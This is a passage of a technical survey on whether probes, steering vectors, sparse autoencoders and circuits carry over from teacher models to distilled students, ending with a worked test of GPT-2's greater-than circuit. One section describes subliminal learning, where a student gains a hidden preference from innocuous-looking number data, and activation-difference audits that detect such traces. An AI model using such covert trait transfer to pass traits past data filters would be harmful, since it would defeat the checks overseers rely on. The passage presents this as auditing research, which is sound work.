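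Sadeghi and Becker (2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) transferred probes and steering vectors between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Across six directed pairs of models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The maps between models may be partly responsible, since they explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on texts about these concepts. Alpman and Altun also tried writing rotated activations back into a model, but their preliminary experiments failed the criteria they had set in advance.

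A good probe isn't necessarily a good steering vector, even in the same model. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions after scaling each to change predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean-difference vector did. Avoiding directions in which examples of the same class vary widely helps the probe classify, but the model may respond most strongly along one of those directions.

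Within a model family, the results are mixed. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved vectors that control the language of the response between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. A map computed only from the models' unembeddings converted the vectors for use in the larger model, where in most cases they had effects similar to those in the smaller ones. This is close to moving a vector from a student back to its teacher, because Meta made the small models by pruning an 8-billion-parameter Llama and then training them partly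 by distillation. The weights they kept after pruning could explain why the transfer worked.

A steering vector is also applied at a particular strength and set of positions, and these may not carry over to the student. In their subliminal-learning experiments, Blank and colleagues scaled the teacher's vector by factors from 0.5 to 3, depending on the model and the test. Anyone reusing a vector should therefore try several strengths. They should also measure its side effects, which can differ even when the main effect is the same, as the comparison of Qwen with OLMo showed.

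### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE trained on a base model can often be reused on the fine-tuned version. In a 2024 test that Tsatsos describes, Kissane and colleagues replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstructions of them. An SAE from the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. But for the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations poorly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies a language model that generates text by diffusion. It found that SAEs from the base model worked almost as well as new ones in the instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer.

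These tests measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations as a whole. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that individual features can still change a lot. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations before and after training, both directly and through an SAE trained on the original model. The table shows the average cosine similarities after training on 2,000 examples of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

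| Layer | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Both columns can be right for two reasons. First, activations often share a large component that hardly depends on the input. Suppose this component has length 10 and the part that varies between inputs has length 2. If fine-tuning turned the varying part by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity would still be 100/104, or about 0.96, even though everything specific to the input had changed. An SAE subtracts a learned offset before extracting features, which can remove much of the shared component. Similarly, Tsatsos avoids interpreting raw cosines because a few very large coordinates dominate them.

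The other reason is that features have thresholds. This kind of SAE computes a score *aᵢ* for each feature and sets the feature to zero if the score is below its threshold τᵢ:

$$z_i=\begin{cases}a_i & \text{if } a_i>\tau_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three features have thresholds of 1 and scores of 1.05, 1.05 and 0.95, and fine-tuning changes the scores to 0.95, 1.05 and 1.05. The two sets of scores have a cosine similarity of 0.997. But scores below the threshold become zero, so the feature activations change from (1.05, 1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05, 1.05), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

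A similarity of 0.56 therefore doesn't mean that almost half of the model's computation changed. Chopra didn't compare fine-tuning with a random change of the same size, which might also push many features across their thresholds. But a label such as "fires on legal disclaimers" may be inaccurate after fine-tuning. Tsatsos also describes work by Galichin and colleagues, who found that base-model SAEs reconstruct chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and that features stay relevant but fire in different patterns. Researchers who reuse an SAE should check which texts activate each important feature in the student, especially in late layers.

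Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on real teacher–student pairs in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They distilled three teachers into R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by having the teachers score text that the student generated, then trained a crosscoder on the middle-layer activations of each teacher and of the student before and after distillation.

For the two teachers with 7 billion parameters, the crosscoder found 42 and 30 features that belonged mainly to the teacher. The student acquired none of them. The firing rates of over 98% of the student's frequently used features changed by less than 20%. Some of the larger changes matched the teacher closely. One teacher was made by further reinforcement learning on the student. A feature for the word "Wait" fired 34% less often in that teacher than in the original student, and 35% less often in the student after distillation.

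In these pairs, only findings about features the student shares with the teacher are a reasonable starting point for studying the student. But one of the larger teachers barely changed the student's behaviour, so there was little to inherit. The crosscoder was also trained on all three models at once, so this doesn't test whether a teacher's existing SAE can be applied to its student.

Moving an SAE between models of different widths works less well. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues mapped one from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B version, it left up to 42% of the variance in activations unexplained. This is partly because the smaller model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one 3,584, so the moved SAE can't detect anything outside a 2,304-dimensional subspace. An SAE moved from a wide teacher to a narrow student avoids this limit, but the student may be too narrow to represent all the teacher's features.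 A moved SAE can also be a starting point for training a new one, which saved 30% to 50% of the compute in the smaller Pythia models.

### Circuits

Evidence about circuits also comes mostly from base models and their fine-tuned versions. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that circuits for most of its mathematical tasks were more than 80% faithful before and throughout fine-tuning, meaning they reproduced most of the model's behaviour on the task. But the researchers searched for a circuit again at each checkpoint, so high faithfulness doesn't show that the circuit stayed the same.

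Stronger evidence comes from a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues of how models track which entity has which attribute. According to Tsatsos, the study found that the same components did the same job after fine-tuning, only more strongly. Refusal seems less stable, since Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that some post-training methods create a distinct refusal mechanism. We can't assume that a circuit will survive just because another circuit in the same model did.

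If two models share coordinates, researchers can also test their compatibility by passing activations from one to the other. *Representational Inertia* (2026) inserts a base model's activations into its fine-tuned version and reports that this can reverse the fine-tuned behaviour. The fine-tuned model's later layers can evidently still use the output of the base model's earlier layers.

DistilGPT-2 is the clearest case of a known circuit in a distilled student, but it started with layers copied from its teacher, so it is a poor guide to students that start from other weights. An automated search for circuits in a new student is a useful first step, though *APP* (2025) warns that such searches can be noisy and can miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

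### Traces of the training data

Researchers with access to a student's starting weights can also learn something about its training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations on ordinary web text before and after they are fine-tuned on unrelated data. For each of the first five token positions, the researchers averaged the change in middle-layer activations across 10,000 texts. They then translated these averages into related words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

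The experiments covered 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as giving risky financial advice. An AI agent that could see the results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

One of the models was a subliminal-learning student that had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. The change in its activations on web text pointed to words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". The agent wrongly concluded that the training data was about cats and pets, but it had identified what the student learned from that data. A filter that reads the data checks its content rather than its effect on the student, so the two checks complement each other.

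The traces seem to come from overfitting to something all the training examples share. When researchers removed the average change from the activations, models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned its intended behaviour less well. The method may therefore find little in a student trained on a broad mixture, and a missing trace doesn't show that the data was harmless.

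### Testbeds that are themselves students

Some popular models for interpretability research are distilled students. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models to match a larger model's probabilities, and trained only the 27-billion-parameter version from scratch. The Gemma 3 models are distilled too, so Chopra's experiments began with a model that was already a student.

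This affects how far we can generalise from findings about how these models work, but it doesn't invalidate the findings. If Gemma 2 2B and 9B represent something in the same way, they may have learned it from a common teacher, so the resemblance is weak evidence that language models converge on it independently. The Pythia models in Chen, Merullo and colleagues' study are a better comparison, although they share training data.

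Researchers could also use Gemma 2 to study inheritance directly. The Gemma 2 report mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the 27-billion-parameter model, or one like it, taught the 9-billion one. Researchers could compare these two models using the methods above. For the same report, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The distilled version averaged 67.7 across three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the version trained from scratch. The report compares only their performance, but comparing their circuits would help show what the teacher contributed.

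### What to presume and what to retest

The table gives a reasonable starting assumption for each kind of student.

| Student's starting weights | What to presume | What to retest | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the teacher | Copied heads and MLPs start with the teacher's weights, in known places | Whether they still work together, alarm thresholds, feature labels | Run the task, then ablate the copied components |
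| Same as the teacher's | Probes and SAEs from the shared base often work on both models | Anything the teacher learned after the models separated | Apply the tool unchanged to a few hundred labelled prompts |
| Different pretrained weights | Findings about the student's own base often hold. Those about the teacher may hold for common properties of text, in different directions | Every location, direction and causal claim taken from the teacher | Fit a rotation on about 600 unlabelled sentences, then compare the moved probe with a new one |
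| Random | Only what a similar model would learn without the teacher | Everything | Fit the same rotation, and repeat the test on a model trained without the teacher |

The logit-distance bound implies that a student that starts from random weights but closely matches its teacher's logits should also have a similar final layer, though its circuits may differ.

### Taking the greater-than circuit to a new student

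Suppose a new student has eight layers of 12 heads each, started from random weights, and learned from GPT-2's probabilities. We want to know whether it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" using the same circuit that researchers found in GPT-2.

We first check whether the student can do the task and reads two-digit endings as single tokens, as GPT-2 does here. If it splits them into separate digits, it needs at least a partly different circuit. We can measure performance as *m*, the total probability of endings above 32 minus that of endings up to 32. We also need a corrupted prompt in which the war starts in 1701, which makes nearly every ending valid and lowers *m*.

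GPT-2's most important head for this task is L9H1, but we can't use its number to find the student's counterpart unless the student's layers were copied from GPT-2. We replace the output of each of the student's 96 heads in turn with its output on the corrupted prompt, and look for a large drop in *m*. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this "noising" and the reverse "denoising". The best candidate should also attend from the end of the prompt to the "32".

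If *m* is 0.70 on the clean prompt and 0.10 on the corrupted one, and denoising the candidate head raises it to 0.52, the head restores 70% of the difference. This shows that the head matters, but not that it carries the starting year. The next table lists tests that can separate these possibilities. We should also run them on GPT-2 to see how large each effect is in the teacher.

| Intervention | Result that supports a shared circuit | Result that counts against it |
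|---|---|---|
| Noise the candidate, alone and with possible backup heads | *m* falls sharply | *m* hardly changes |
| Insert the candidate's output from a prompt starting in 1758 | Endings from 33 to 58 become unlikely, and later ones stay likely | All endings change about equally |
| Patch only the path from early heads to the candidate, again using 1758 | The cut-off moves towards 58 | The cut-off stays at 32 |
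| Patch only the path from the candidate to later MLPs | The share of the effect is similar to that in GPT-2 | The effect takes a different route |

The swap to 1758 is the most informative of these, because we can predict specifically how it should change the answers. It can also show whether the student uses a different rule. After the swap, a student that has only learned that wars last a few years would put nearly all the probability on endings just above 58, while a student that compares years would still treat endings such as 90 as plausible.

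We can then try the intervention across models by taking the difference between L9H1's outputs for 1758 and 1732 in GPT-2, mapping it into the student with *M*, and adding it where the candidate writes its output. If the cut-off moves towards 58, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the student can use the teacher's representation of the year. We could conclude less from a failure, since *M* may have lost the relevant direction.

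If the student passes the tests within its own network, we can reuse the explanation of how the teacher does the task, with new head numbers. This holds even if a model trained without a teacher also passes. To claim that the student inherited the circuit, we would also need to show that several models trained without a teacher pass less often than the student or resemble GPT-2 less closely.
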